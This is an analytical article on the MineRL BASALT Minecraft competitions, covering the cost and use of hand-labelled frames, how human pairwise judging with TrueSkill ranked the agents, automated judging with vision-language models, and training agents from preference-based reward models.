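The rest of the difference comes from labels that didn't add an image to the final set. At one cent each, the workers' $159.98 paid for 15,998 labels, or 1.8 for every image in the set (calculations). Baker and colleagues don't explain the surplus, but they describe the total as spending on "labeling experiments", so it may include trial rounds. Several workers may also have labelled the same image. The team seems to have discarded some images to get the proportions it wanted, since the number of images in each category is round.

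OpenAI assumed that each label took five seconds, which gives the hourly rate of $7.20. At that speed, the whole job took about 22 hours, or four and a half hours per worker (calculations). The resulting classifier then had to sort about 2.9 billion frames. Paying people one cent per frame to do that would have cost $29 million before fees (calculations).

### Twelve scenes for KAIROS

KAIROS, the team that won BASALT in 2021, needed labels because the competition rules gave an agent only the game picture and its inventory, with no coordinates and no signal that it had entered a cave. The team labelled 81,888 frames from the organisers' demonstrations (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*). Each frame was given one or more of twelve scene types, or "none" if it showed nothing relevant.

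The table shows five of the thirteen labels. The others covered caves seen from outside, large bodies of water, distant mountains, walls, finished waterfalls, pens, houses, and animals inside a pen.

| Label | Share | Images (calculation) | What the agent did when it recognised the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | About 44,600 | Carried on |
| Animals in view | 9.4% | About 7,700 | Marked the place on a map |
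| Open space | 7.3% | About 6,000 | Started building a pen or house |
| At the top of a mountain | 4.0% | About 3,300 | Started making a waterfall |
| Inside a cave | 1.3% | About 1,060 | Threw a snowball to end the episode |

A classifier that always answered "none" would be right more than half the time. To prevent this, the team drew training images from the rarer classes more often. If $N_i$ of the $M$ labels belong to class $i$, the formula for sampling that class is

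$$P(x_i) = 1 - \frac{N_i}{M}$$

These values add up to about 12 across the thirteen classes, so dividing each by that total gives probabilities. The share of "none" images in training then falls from 54.5% to 3.8%, and the share of cave interiors rises from 1.3% to 8.2%. On average, training used each cave image about 90 times as often as each "none" image (calculations). However, repeating the same 1,060 frames, which amount to less than a minute of play, doesn't add variety.

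KAIROS used over nine times as many labelled images as OpenAI. Its task was harder, with thirteen labels instead of three and images of only 64 by 64 pixels. OpenAI also started from CLIP, a pretrained network, whereas KAIROS's description mentions none.

### The time and price of KAIROS's labels

Goecks and colleagues write that "we labeled" the images, but give no names, hours or wages. The labellers were therefore probably team members. VPT's rates give a rough estimate of what the work would have cost:

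| Time per image | Total time (estimate) | Pay at one cent per image (estimate) | With Amazon's fees (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 114 hours | $819 | $1,638 |
| 3 seconds | 68 hours | $819 | $1,638 |

KAIROS may well have worked faster. Its labelling tool showed a frame beside the list of options, and one key press both chose a label and brought up the next frame. More than half the frames needed only the key for "none". If the tool showed neighbouring frames in order, most would have looked almost the same as the one before. At one second per frame, the labelling would have taken 23 hours (calculation).

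The competition allowed ten hours of human feedback while the organisers retrained the best agents. Making all the labels in that time would have required labelling more than two images a second (calculation). Shah and colleagues report that none of the top teams used human feedback at that stage, so KAIROS must have made its labels beforehand.

### Three ways to a similar average

The top three teams in 2021 finished close together with very different methods. Obsidian and NotYourRL both learned from the demonstrations, Obsidian with IQ-Learn and NotYourRL with an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. Neither team's final agents used frame labels. Scores are relative to other agents on the same task, and higher is better.

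| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Organisers' cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task, its average would have been −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL (calculations). NotYourRL did best on the animal pen, and Obsidian did well on both the cave and the pen. No team made much progress on the house.

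KAIROS did poorly on the cave task, even though that task depended most directly on its labels. The agent walked around until the classifier recognised a cave interior, then ended the episode. It scored about the same as the cloning baseline, which had no labels. The classifier may have been inaccurate because it had so few cave images, or the agent may have had trouble reaching a cave. Goecks and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

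### What the hand-written routines contributed

In the waterfall task, KAIROS's agent used a navigation network, trained by behavioural cloning, to climb a mountain. When the classifier recognised the top, hand-written code took over. The agent then stacked blocks to make the waterfall higher, looked down, selected the bucket and poured out the water. Finally, it walked forward, turned round and threw a snowball to take the picture.

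KAIROS's agent poured every time it reached that line of code, which solved the problem of the click being rare. For pens and houses, the code repeated the building actions from a human demonstration once the agent had found open ground.

The team also wrote a program that estimated the agent's position from the agent's key presses. Walking covers about 0.216 metres per frame, so the program could add up the steps and turns to draw a map. This let the agent return to animals it had seen earlier and lead them to the pen. But the program couldn't reliably detect when the agent was stuck behind an obstacle, so it kept counting steps and the map drifted.

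Goecks and colleagues tested their design by comparing four kinds of player. Seven people watched pairs of videos and made 268 comparisons. The table shows TrueSkill ratings for how well each player did the task, and the ratings have standard deviations of 1.2 to 2.5 points.

| Player | Classifier and routines | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | 24.3 | 15.2 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
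| Routines with random exploration | Yes | 24.3 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Routines with cloned navigation (KAIROS) | Yes | 25.1 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| Human demonstrations | | 32.9 | 24.4 | 33.9 | 39.1 |

The routines made little difference to cave-finding, where the only task-specific one was throwing a snowball. They helped most with the waterfall and house tasks, where they did the building. Even an agent that explored at random beat behavioural cloning by eight points on the waterfall task.

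This experiment can't show how much the frame labels contributed, because both agents with routines also had the classifier. Goecks and colleagues call the agent with random exploration "engineered", but it depended on the same 81,888 labels. Isolating the labels' effect would have required an agent with the same routines but a cruder trigger, such as starting the waterfall after a minute of climbing. Training the classifier on a tenth of the labels would have shown whether KAIROS needed so many. The labels were a necessary part of a system that worked, but most of its advantage probably came from the code that the classifier triggered.

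KAIROS's agent rated higher than the human demonstrations on the waterfall task, and judges preferred it in 70% of direct comparisons. This is weak evidence of superhuman skill, because the 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and six possible pairings, so each percentage is based on only about 11 comparisons (calculation). Goecks and colleagues also note that the people in the recordings were not always able or willing to do the task as described.

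### What GoUp labelled in 2022

GoUp, the top-rated team the following year, also combined labelled images with scripts. Its members labelled frames from the competition's demonstrations by hand. Milani and colleagues list what they used:

| Target | Images | Type of label |
|---|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 | What is in the image and where |
| Animals | 4,000 | What is in the image and where |
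| Flat ground | 10,000 (half with, half without) | Yes or no |
| Mountain top | 1,750 (250 with, 1,500 without) | Yes or no |

The total is 25,750 images, less than a third of KAIROS's (calculation). At VPT's rates, labeling them would have taken 36 hours and cost $258 before fees (estimates). The actual effort was probably greater, because 14,000 of the images also needed the position of each object marked, which takes longer than choosing a category.

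Positions are useful to an agent that has to walk up to a particular pig. KAIROS had labelled whole images partly because its images were so small, while GoUp could use the sharper images of the 2022 competition. GoUp's agents also started with a fine-tuned version of VPT for moving around.

GoUp used scripts as well as labels. When the classifier identified the ground as flat, a script made the agent take a few actions and checked how the picture changed. The agent could also dig or place blocks to level the ground, and if that failed, it moved on. A classifier can be less accurate if a second check catches some of its mistakes. To build a house, GoUp ran prepared action sequences for pillars, walls and doors, and used straight lines in the picture to keep the agent facing the right way.

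GoUp scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.13 for second-placed UniTeam and −0.32 for the cloning baseline. (Milani and colleagues give GoUp's overall score as 2.09 in their text, but their task scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73.) Most of GoUp's lead came from the waterfall task, where it scored 1.21 to UniTeam's −0.10, and the house task, where it scored 1.11 to 0.04. UniTeam, which copied actions from similar moments in the demonstrations, scored higher at finding caves, 0.56 to 0.31, although GoUp had labelled 10,000 images of caves and holes.

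In both years, the winning team's advantage was largest where scripts did the building, and a team without frame labels did better than the winner at finding caves. The teams differed in many other ways, but the pattern fits KAIROS's own experiment.

An agent can sometimes get its cue without labels. Voggite, which came third in 2022, used the agent's own actions. Once the agent had poured its bucket, creating the waterfall, the program made the agent more likely to climb down for the picture. Voggite had the second-best waterfall score, 0.43, although it also gave extra weight to rare actions in training. This method works for events that the agent causes, but it can't detect that the agent has walked into a cave.

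### Pretrained models and human labels

OpenAI's video filter used a pretrained model, CLIP, to produce a general description of each image, so people only had to show which differences mattered for VPT. *Pixels to Play*, which trains agents for other games, uses a commercial vision-language model for similar filtering. The dataset *CraftSight Minecraft* has frame labels much like KAIROS's, including water, drop-offs, dark caves and buildings, and a column for the annotation method.

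A team building an agent like KAIROS's could have a vision-language model label the frames, then train a small classifier on those labels. A small classifier would help because the agent acts 20 times a second, and a large model may be too slow to run at every step. People would still need to label a sample to measure the vision-language model's errors. They would also have to decide what counts as a good view of a waterfall, which is harder than deciding whether the screen shows a row of hearts.

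## Pairwise judgments for ranking agents

Vision-language models can label caves and animals, but people still have to judge which of two waterfalls is more scenic. Human judges made such comparisons in both BASALT competitions, and their choices decided the winners.

### One judgment from start to finish

In 2022, the organisers hired judges through Mechanical Turk. For each job, a website picked one of the four tasks at random and showed the worker two videos of different players attempting it. Both videos began at the same spot in the same world, so neither player had a better starting location. The software chose the pair whose result would most reduce uncertainty in the ratings.

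The page also showed the task description and examples of good attempts. For FindCave, it then asked:

- Did either player find and enter a cave?
- Who found one fastest?
- Who moved more quickly and efficiently?
- Who was better at searching new areas?
- Who was better at heading for places likely to have caves?
- Who was better at noticing caves that came into view?
- Who was better at ending the game once inside a cave?
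- Who seemed more human-like?

The judge also chose left, right or a draw for the attempt as a whole, and had to give reasons in at least 100 characters. The answers averaged 37 words (calculation). One judge of a cave search wrote that the "Left player went AFK" (away from keyboard).

Only the overall choice affects an agent's rating, but the answers to narrower questions help explain it. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp's agent was reasonably good at heading for areas likely to have caves but struggled to find one. They suspect its cave detector was the cause. A team can act on a specific suspected fault more easily than on a low score for the whole task.

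### How TrueSkill turns choices into ratings

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006, describes each player's skill with two numbers: a best estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. BASALT agents have a separate rating for each task. Suppose agent A beats agent B. Leaving out the allowance for draws, the update is

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}$$

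$$\mu_A \leftarrow \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_B \leftarrow \mu_B - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\,w(t)\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ represents luck, since a good agent sometimes has a bad attempt. The functions are $v(t) = \varphi(t)/\Phi(t)$ and $w(t) = v(t)\,(v(t) + t)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under it to the left of $t$. That area is also A's chance of winning, according to the ratings before the match. An unexpected win makes $v$ large, so it moves the ratings further than an expected one.

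The table shows calculated results for two new agents, using TrueSkill's usual starting values, $\mu = 25$, $\sigma = 8.33$ and $\beta = 4.17$. BASALT may have used different settings.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any match | 25.0 ± 8.3 | 25.0 ± 8.3 |
| A wins the first match | 29.2 ± 7.2 | 20.8 ± 7.2 |
| A also wins the second | 31.0 ± 6.6 | 19.0 ± 6.6 |
| B wins the second instead | 23.5 ± 6.1 | 26.5 ± 6.1 |

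After the first match, A has a 76% chance of winning the second. If A wins, each rating moves by 1.8 points, compared with 5.7 if B wins. In the last row, B is ahead even though each agent has won once. This happens because TrueSkill processes matches one at a time with an approximation, so the order matters. The effect fades as the uncertainty falls.

A draw moves two different ratings closer together and reduces their uncertainty. The system can compare agents that have never been paired, because beating a strong opponent is evidence about how an agent would do against a weaker one.

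Uncertainty falls quickly at first and then slowly. With these settings and no draws, an agent needs roughly 110 matches against equally skilled opponents to reduce its uncertainty to 0.7, and about four times as many to halve it again (calculations).

This slow improvement is a problem when two agents are closely matched. An even match is the most informative kind, because nobody can predict the result, but the gap that the judges have to detect is also small. Suppose the better agent wins a share $p$ of the matches that don't end in a draw. A simple rule is to keep going until its lead over 50% is two standard errors, which takes about

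$$n \approx \frac{1}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

decided matches. The next table adds the draws that judges would give along the way, at the highest rate for any task in 2022 and at the overall rate in 2021 (all calculations).

| Better agent's share of decided matches | Decided matches needed | Judgments needed if 44% are draws | Judgments needed if 80% are draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 6 | About 11 | About 31 |
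| 70% | 25 | About 45 | 125 |
| 60% | 100 | About 179 | 500 |
| 55% | 400 | About 714 | 2,000 |

TrueSkill can work with fewer direct comparisons than this because it also uses each agent's results against the other agents. But halving the gap between two agents still quadruples the number of comparisons needed to measure it.

### What 3,049 judgments cost

The 2022 organisers spent $14,849.16 on judging. They kept 3,049 judgments, so each one cost $4.87 (calculation). The judgments came from 65 workers and took 273 hours.

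| Task | Judgments | Hours | Average time | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 60 | 5.0 min | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 56 | 4.9 min | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 81 | 5.3 min | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 76 | 6.3 min | 44% |
| All tasks | 3,049 | 273 | 5.4 min (calculation) | 37% (calculation) |

Workers received $3.75 per judgment. The organisers had expected each judgment to take 15 minutes, or $15 an hour. By the organisers' average, judgments took 5.12 minutes, so workers earned $43.95 an hour, more than twice what the contractors earned for playing. The hours in the table give a slightly longer average and a rate of about $42 an hour (calculation).

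The 3,049 judgments cost $11,434 at $3.75 each (calculation). The remaining $3,415 of the bill probably covered Amazon's fees, bonuses for workers who helped fix the form, and perhaps some judgments the organisers later threw out.

A short trial would have revealed that the time estimate was wrong. Paying $15 an hour for the time judges actually took would have cost $1.28 per judgment, or about $3,900 in total before fees (calculations). The generous pay may have attracted careful workers, but the organisers didn't try a lower rate, so the benefit is unknown.

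The short times also suggest that judges may not have watched every video in full at normal speed. They spent an average of 6.3 minutes on each pair of house videos, including the questions and written reasons, while a single contractor demonstration of that task averages 6.5 minutes. Unless most agents ended their attempts early, judges must have skipped parts or played the videos faster. They could still see whether a house was standing at the end, but they might miss a few seconds in which the agent damaged someone else's house.

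Seventeen agents, including the two human players, form 136 possible pairs, or 544 combinations of pair and task over four tasks. If the judgments were spread evenly, each combination would receive about 5.6 (calculations), far too few to separate similar agents by their direct matches alone. The ratings are more reliable than this low count implies, because each agent took part in an average of about 90 judgments per task (calculation). The actual spread was uneven because the software selected informative pairs more often.

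Draws made the judging more expensive. Dividing the total cost by only the 1,914 judgments that picked a winner gives $7.76 per judgment (calculations). Milani and colleagues collected extra judgments for the animal-pen and house tasks because so many were draws. The draws were valid, since two agents that wander around a village without building anything do equally badly at the house task.

### Choosing and checking the judges

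Only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 10,000 tasks, with at least 99% of their work accepted, could see the job. They also had to pass an eight-question quiz about Minecraft by correctly ticking or leaving blank at least 65% of the boxes. Random guessing would average 50%, so the quiz tested basic knowledge. The job description asked for at least five hours' experience of the game.

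Milani and colleagues then read the written reasons and removed 417 answers, 12% of the 3,466 they had collected (calculation). Some reasons repeated earlier ones or had nothing to do with the videos. The published data includes an anonymous list of workers who fell below the organisers' standards, for example by giving the same answer to every task. Milani and colleagues found the written reasons very helpful for detecting poor work and recommend collecting them in future competitions.

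No single judge dominated the results. About ten workers gave more than 100 judgments each, and the busiest supplied 10% of the total.

An agent that pressed keys at random was another check on whether the judges were paying attention. If they were, it should lose on almost every question except which player did the least harm, since an agent that achieves little also damages little. It came last on all four tasks, which shows that the judges could tell random behaviour from an attempt at the task, but not that they could reliably separate two mediocre attempts.

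The best evidence of whether the judgments are reliable would be how often different judges agreed about the same two videos. Milani and colleagues don't report this, and TrueSkill's uncertainty is not a full substitute because it shrinks as judgments accumulate, even if all the judges share a bias, such as preferring a player who moves around a lot.

### The 2022 ratings

The organisers put the TrueSkill estimates for each task on a common scale by subtracting the task's average estimate and dividing by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. A score of zero is therefore the group's average on that task. Dividing by at least 1 keeps tiny differences from looking large on a task that everyone failed. The overall score is the average of the four task scores.

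| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp trailed the weaker human player by 1.44 points and led the cloning baseline by 1.05 (calculations). The human players were two of the paper's authors, experts who knew exactly what the tasks required. A typical player might have scored lower, but the gap is so large that their advantage is unlikely to explain all of it.

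GoUp's first place is also fairly secure, with a lead of 0.60 over UniTeam (calculation). The order below that is less certain, because Voggite was only 0.07 behind UniTeam and seven other teams finished between −0.15 and −0.37. According to the competition account, 11 teams beat the baselines, but only eight are above the cloning baseline on its leaderboard.

Milani and colleagues also used software to classify the tone of the written reasons. It rated 92% of the reasons as positive in comparisons involving either human, 74% for GoUp, 66% for UniTeam, 65% for the cloning baseline and 63% for the random agent. The order matches the ratings, but the differences among the last three were not statistically significant, so tone is a poor substitute for asking who won. One reason may be that praise in a comparison involving the random agent is often about its opponent.

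### Why 2021 left three teams almost level

The first competition had two rounds of judging. In the first round, website visitors and entrants compared videos. To attract them, AIcrowd gave an entry in a $500 lottery for each comparison. Paid contractors then judged the leading agents. The organisers barred entrants from this second round because they might vote against rivals to win a prize.

The volunteer round was cheap, but it didn't produce enough judgments for a reliable public leaderboard. The final ranking was completely different from the public one. Shah and colleagues think the unreliable leaderboard may have discouraged people, because entrants had no useful feedback while developing their agents. They recommend that future organisers make the public ranking accurate or remove it.

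For the final ranking, Shah and colleagues collected thousands of comparisons, until the order was reasonably stable. The typical uncertainty in an agent's TrueSkill score on a task was still about 0.7. That was too large to separate KAIROS, Obsidian and NotYourRL, whose averages ranged only from 0.67 to 0.55.

The judging could identify the best three teams, which were well ahead of fourth-placed mina on 0.05, but could not rank them against each other. On the house task, all the teams had similar scores, so the organisers divided the scores by 1 and the uncertainty stayed at 0.7. That task alone adds about 0.18 to the uncertainty of each team's four-task average, and about 0.25 to the uncertainty of the difference between two teams (calculations). The gap between first and third place was only 0.12.

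Draws were a large part of the problem. They made up 80% of judgments in 2021 and 37% in 2022. Milani and colleagues see the lower rate as a sign that the new system worked, but note that the change from a small pool of contractors to Mechanical Turk may have caused it. The agents had also changed. VPT gave every team an agent that could already walk around, so differences in what the agents did next were easier to see. Having to write reasons may also have made judges look harder for a difference or simply choose a side, and fewer draws are useful only if the extra choices are accurate.

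Judging also took longer than the organisers had planned. They announced the winners only about a week before the competition workshop, and Shah and colleagues recommend allowing three months.

### Why a score from one year means nothing in the next

A BASALT score depends on who else is in the group. For example, three agents with TrueSkill estimates of 20, 25 and 30 have normalised scores of −1, 0 and 1. If two human players with estimates of 45 join, the agents' scores fall to about −1.13, −0.70 and −0.26 (calculations), so even the best agent is below average, although its own performance hasn't changed.

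GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 can't be compared directly with KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021, because the leaderboards ranked different players. The 2022 leaderboard included two human players and the 2021 one had none. The cloning baselines also differed, since the 2022 version started from VPT. KAIROS entered again in 2022 and scored −0.36, but with a different method and against different opponents.

Teams could link separate evaluations by using a shared opponent, provided that the tasks and the way of judging stayed the same. For GROOT, Cai and colleagues used Elo, the chess rating system, and fixed VPT's rating at 1,500, so another team could use the same VPT agent as its reference point. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, 4 if they were rated equally and at most 8 for an upset (calculated from the GROOT settings). Elo ratings don't include a measure of uncertainty, so a rating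 based on five judgments looks as reliable as one based on 500.

BEDD offers a more direct solution for BASALT. Milani and colleagues published the videos of all 17 agents, the judgments and the code for the judging website. A team with a new agent can run it in the same worlds and pay judges to compare its videos with the old ones. Collecting about 359 judgments, the average per agent in 2022, would cost roughly $1,750 at the 2022 price (calculations). The team could pay less by setting a more realistic time for each judgment.

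### Replacing the judges with a model

Even a few hundred dollars per version is too much for routine testing during development. Milani and colleagues propose automated judging for quick feedback, but their benchmark rules require people to do the final evaluation.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, built an automated judge for Minecraft around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. It works in three steps:

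1. GPT-4o reads the task description and writes criteria for six qualities: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity.
2. A program takes one frame in every 30 from the video, or one every 1.5 seconds.
3. GPT-4o looks at these frames, lists evidence for each criterion and gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The program compares two videos by their scores. A 12-minute house video would give the model 480 images (calculation). These should be enough to show whether the walls are finished, but the model could miss a blow to a villager if it fell between two frames.

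Zheng and colleagues tested the judge against 20 experienced players, who passed a quiz adapted from BASALT's. The players compared pairs of videos, and the researchers kept the 236 pairs for which someone had picked a winner. The table shows each automated method's F1 score for predicting that winner on task progress, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Automated judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
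|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, an earlier model trained on Minecraft video | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM, an open model | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| JarvisVLA, an open model | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

The paper's headline figure of 91.5% agreement with people is an average over all six qualities. Agreement was 84% on task progress, the quality closest to BASALT's question of who did the task better. GPT-4o was also worse than both open models at judging crafting, where Zheng and colleagues say that success can depend on small details. Each category had only about 47 pairs on average (calculation), so a few different answers could change these results noticeably.

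The test also left out ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad, so the MCU figures don't show whether GPT-4o can recognise when neither agent deserved to win. A model judge for BASALT would have to do this, because more than a third of BASALT judgments were draws.

A second test, in which people and GPT-4o scored single videos, gave more reassuring results. For task progress, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's was 0.78, compared with 0.83 between two people scoring the same video. For creativity, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, and much of its apparent error may come from disagreement among the human judges.

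Labelling 30 samples cost 8.1 times as much with people as with the automated judge and took 4.8 times as long. If the same cost ratio applied to BASALT, an automated judgment would cost about $0.60 (calculation), though the tasks and the workers' pay differed.

Another advantage of scoring one video at a time is that the score doesn't depend on the other agents. Results from different years would be comparable if they used the same criteria and the same version of the model. A team would have to keep the old videos so it could score them again whenever the model changed.

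Later tests on other material suggest that models are better at ranking whole groups than at judging single cases.

| Test | What the model judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *BrowserArena* (2025) | Pairs of agents using websites, ties allowed | 68% with a text log and animations, 48% with animations alone |
| *SWE-Game* (2026) | Whether functions in agent-made games worked | About 78% balanced accuracy from video |
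| *PlaySuite* (2026) | Progress in 60 videos of play in other games | Within one of five levels in 90.4% of comparisons |
| *WorldCast* (2026) | Pairs of generated visuals | At least 86% when most people chose the same winner |
| *GameAnything* (2026) | 40 games made by six models | Same ranking of all six models, average error of 8.8 points out of 100 |

*BrowserArena* is the closest to BASALT's format because it allowed ties, and it has the weakest result. GPT-4o did best when it saw only the text log of the agents' actions. When it saw only the animations, it agreed with people less than half the time but reported more confidence. A Minecraft agent doesn't normally produce a readable log, so a judge has to rely on the pictures. However, the test had only 25 tasks, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

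The newer *PlaySuite* result is better. Six people agreed with each other within one level 93.0% of the time. The best of the four models tested agreed with them 91.6% of the time, and the worst 77.3%. But this measure is lenient, because two people choosing levels at random would be within one level of each other 52% of the time (calculation).

Rankings can be right even when many single judgments are wrong, because random errors cancel out. Suppose people choose the better agent in 70% of decided matches, and a model's choice differs from theirs at random in 16%. The model would then choose the better agent in about 64% of matches. Detecting the difference would take 54 model comparisons instead of 25 human ones, but at an eighth of the price each, they would cost about a quarter as much in total (calculations). If the model's errors favour one type of agent, however, more comparisons won't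 correct the ranking.

Evaluators can answer some of the questions without a model to interpret video. In *SWE-Game*, programs that tested the games directly reached 92.6% balanced accuracy, well above the video judge. BASALT bars agents from reading the game's internal state, but evaluators could use it to check whether an agent poured its water or killed a villager. A model could then judge the view and the style of the house, with people checking a sample of its choices.

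BEDD would allow a more relevant test than any of these, and it would need no new human judgments. A researcher could show a current model the same pairs of videos that the 65 workers saw, let it answer "draw", and compare its individual choices and final ranking with theirs.

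## Pairwise judgments for training agents

A model that predicts which of two attempts people will prefer can also provide the reward for training an agent. This would give a score to tasks like MakeWaterfall, which have none. The BASALT organisers wanted to encourage such methods, but few Minecraft agents have learned from human preferences, and there is little evidence that the preferences helped.

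### Turning choices into a reward

A reward model is a neural network that looks at the screen and gives each step a number. Adding up the numbers over a clip $\tau$ gives the clip's predicted reward, $R(\tau)$. Nobody knows what the numbers should be, because people only say which of two clips is better. Training therefore needs a rule that converts two rewards into a probability of each choice. The 2021 proposal by Shah and colleagues gives the usual one, the Boltzmann formula:

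$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

The constant $\beta$ represents how consistent the judge is. The judge picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always picks the clip with the higher reward when $\beta$ is very high.

Let $y$ be 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second. A draw can count as ½. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

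$$L = -y \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) - (1-y) \log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)$$

Suppose a player in the first clip pours water off a cliff, and a player in the second wanders among trees. An untrained model gives the clips rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 27%. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the first reward and lowers the second. If each changes by 0.73, the probability rises to 61% and the loss falls to 0.49 (calculations).

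After many such corrections, reinforcement learning trains the agent on the predicted reward. As the agent learns, it starts to produce clips unlike any that people have judged. If the reward model overrates some useless behaviour, the agent will do more of it. Teams therefore usually alternate between training the agent and collecting judgments on its latest clips.

The formula uses only the difference between two clips' rewards, so adding 0.1 to every step changes nothing when the clips are the same length. This matters in BASALT because the agent decides when to end its episode. A small positive reward at every step would encourage it never to quit, and a small negative one would encourage it to quit immediately. Comparing whole attempts of different lengths would help determine the right constant to add, but it takes judges longer.

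### NotYourRL's substitute for human judges

NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, made the clearest attempt to train a BASALT agent this way. Shah and colleagues describe its method, which adapts one that Ibarz and colleagues published for Atari games in 2018:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations, so that it rates the demonstrator's action above the alternatives.
2. Take pairs of short clips from the demonstrations and the agent's own play, and label the better clip in each pair.
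3. Train a reward model on these labels.
4. Train the agent on the predicted rewards, replaying the demonstrations more often than its own experience.
5. Let the agent play to produce new clips, then return to step 2. Each round adds fewer labels than the one before.

The team didn't have time to collect human judgments for step 2, so a program labelled the clips by three rules. It always ranked clips from human demonstrations above clips from the agent, and clips from the agent above clips from a player pressing keys at random. Otherwise, it ranked clips from later in an episode above earlier ones, because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end.

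On all four tasks, the reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the version trained only by imitation, and the organisers gave it a prize for the most creative research.

NotYourRL's explanation is that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. This is convincing because two of the three rules depend only on who was playing. A model can follow those two rules by learning that people turn the camera smoothly, without learning what a cave is. The agent is then rewarded for playing more like a person, which it had already learned from imitation.

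The third rule labels later clips as better. This gives some information about the task when the clips come from people, because a later clip of a house demonstration usually shows more of the house. But the rule also labels an agent's later clips as better when the agent has wandered around the village for ten minutes and is no closer to having a house.

The model could also have reached 80% accuracy while doing little better than guessing on the early-and-late pairs. If half the pairs compared different kinds of player and the model got all of these right, it needed to get only 60% of the early-and-late pairs right (calculation). The team reported only the overall accuracy, not a breakdown by rule, so it is unclear whether this happened.

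The NotYourRL team believed that real human feedback would "most likely" have made the reward model more useful. People would at least have compared agent clips by how well the agent was doing, which the rules never did. But the agent might have failed to improve even with a perfect reward. VPT needed at least 194,000 hours of play to learn from a reward that a program calculated correctly, whereas the competition allowed four days of computing for all four tasks. The team also judged improvement by watching the agent, so it could have missed a small gain.

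### What ten hours of feedback would buy

The rules allowed teams to use human judges during training. When the organisers retrained the top agents to check for cheating, they offered each team up to ten hours of online human feedback, which people give while the agent trains. Teams could divide the hours among the four tasks as they liked. Contractors would supply the feedback through a text or graphical interface, after at most 30 minutes of instruction.

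Early draft rules in Shah and colleagues' proposal suggested five hours for each task, or twice as much in total (calculation). The limit kept retraining affordable and stopped a team from winning just because it could pay for the most feedback. It also rewarded methods that used people's time efficiently. Prizes depended on the submitted agent, not the retrained copy, but teams had to train the submitted agent within the same limit.

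The 2022 competition kept the ten hours and added a 30-megabyte limit on the data a team could upload. At the file sizes in BEDD, 30 megabytes is about one minute of video (calculation). Teams could shrink their clips or use the demonstrations the organisers supplied, but they could not upload a large library of judged videos. They therefore had to do most of their judging of agent clips within the ten hours.

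The number of judgments this allows depends on what people have to watch and answer. The first row of the table uses the pace of the 2022 ranking form, and the other rows use assumed times. All the totals are calculated.

| What the judge does | Time per judgment | Judgments in ten hours | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches two full attempts and completes the ranking form | 5.4 minutes | 112 | 28 |
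| Watches two full attempts and answers one question | 2.5 minutes | 240 | 60 |
| Watches two 10-second clips in turn and answers one question | 25 seconds | 1,440 | 360 |
| Watches two 5-second clips side by side and answers one question | 10 seconds | 3,600 | 900 |

If 37% of judgments were draws, as in 2022, the ranking form would produce only about 18 clear choices per task (calculation). Reward models usually need hundreds or thousands of judgments, so judging full attempts is too slow for this budget.

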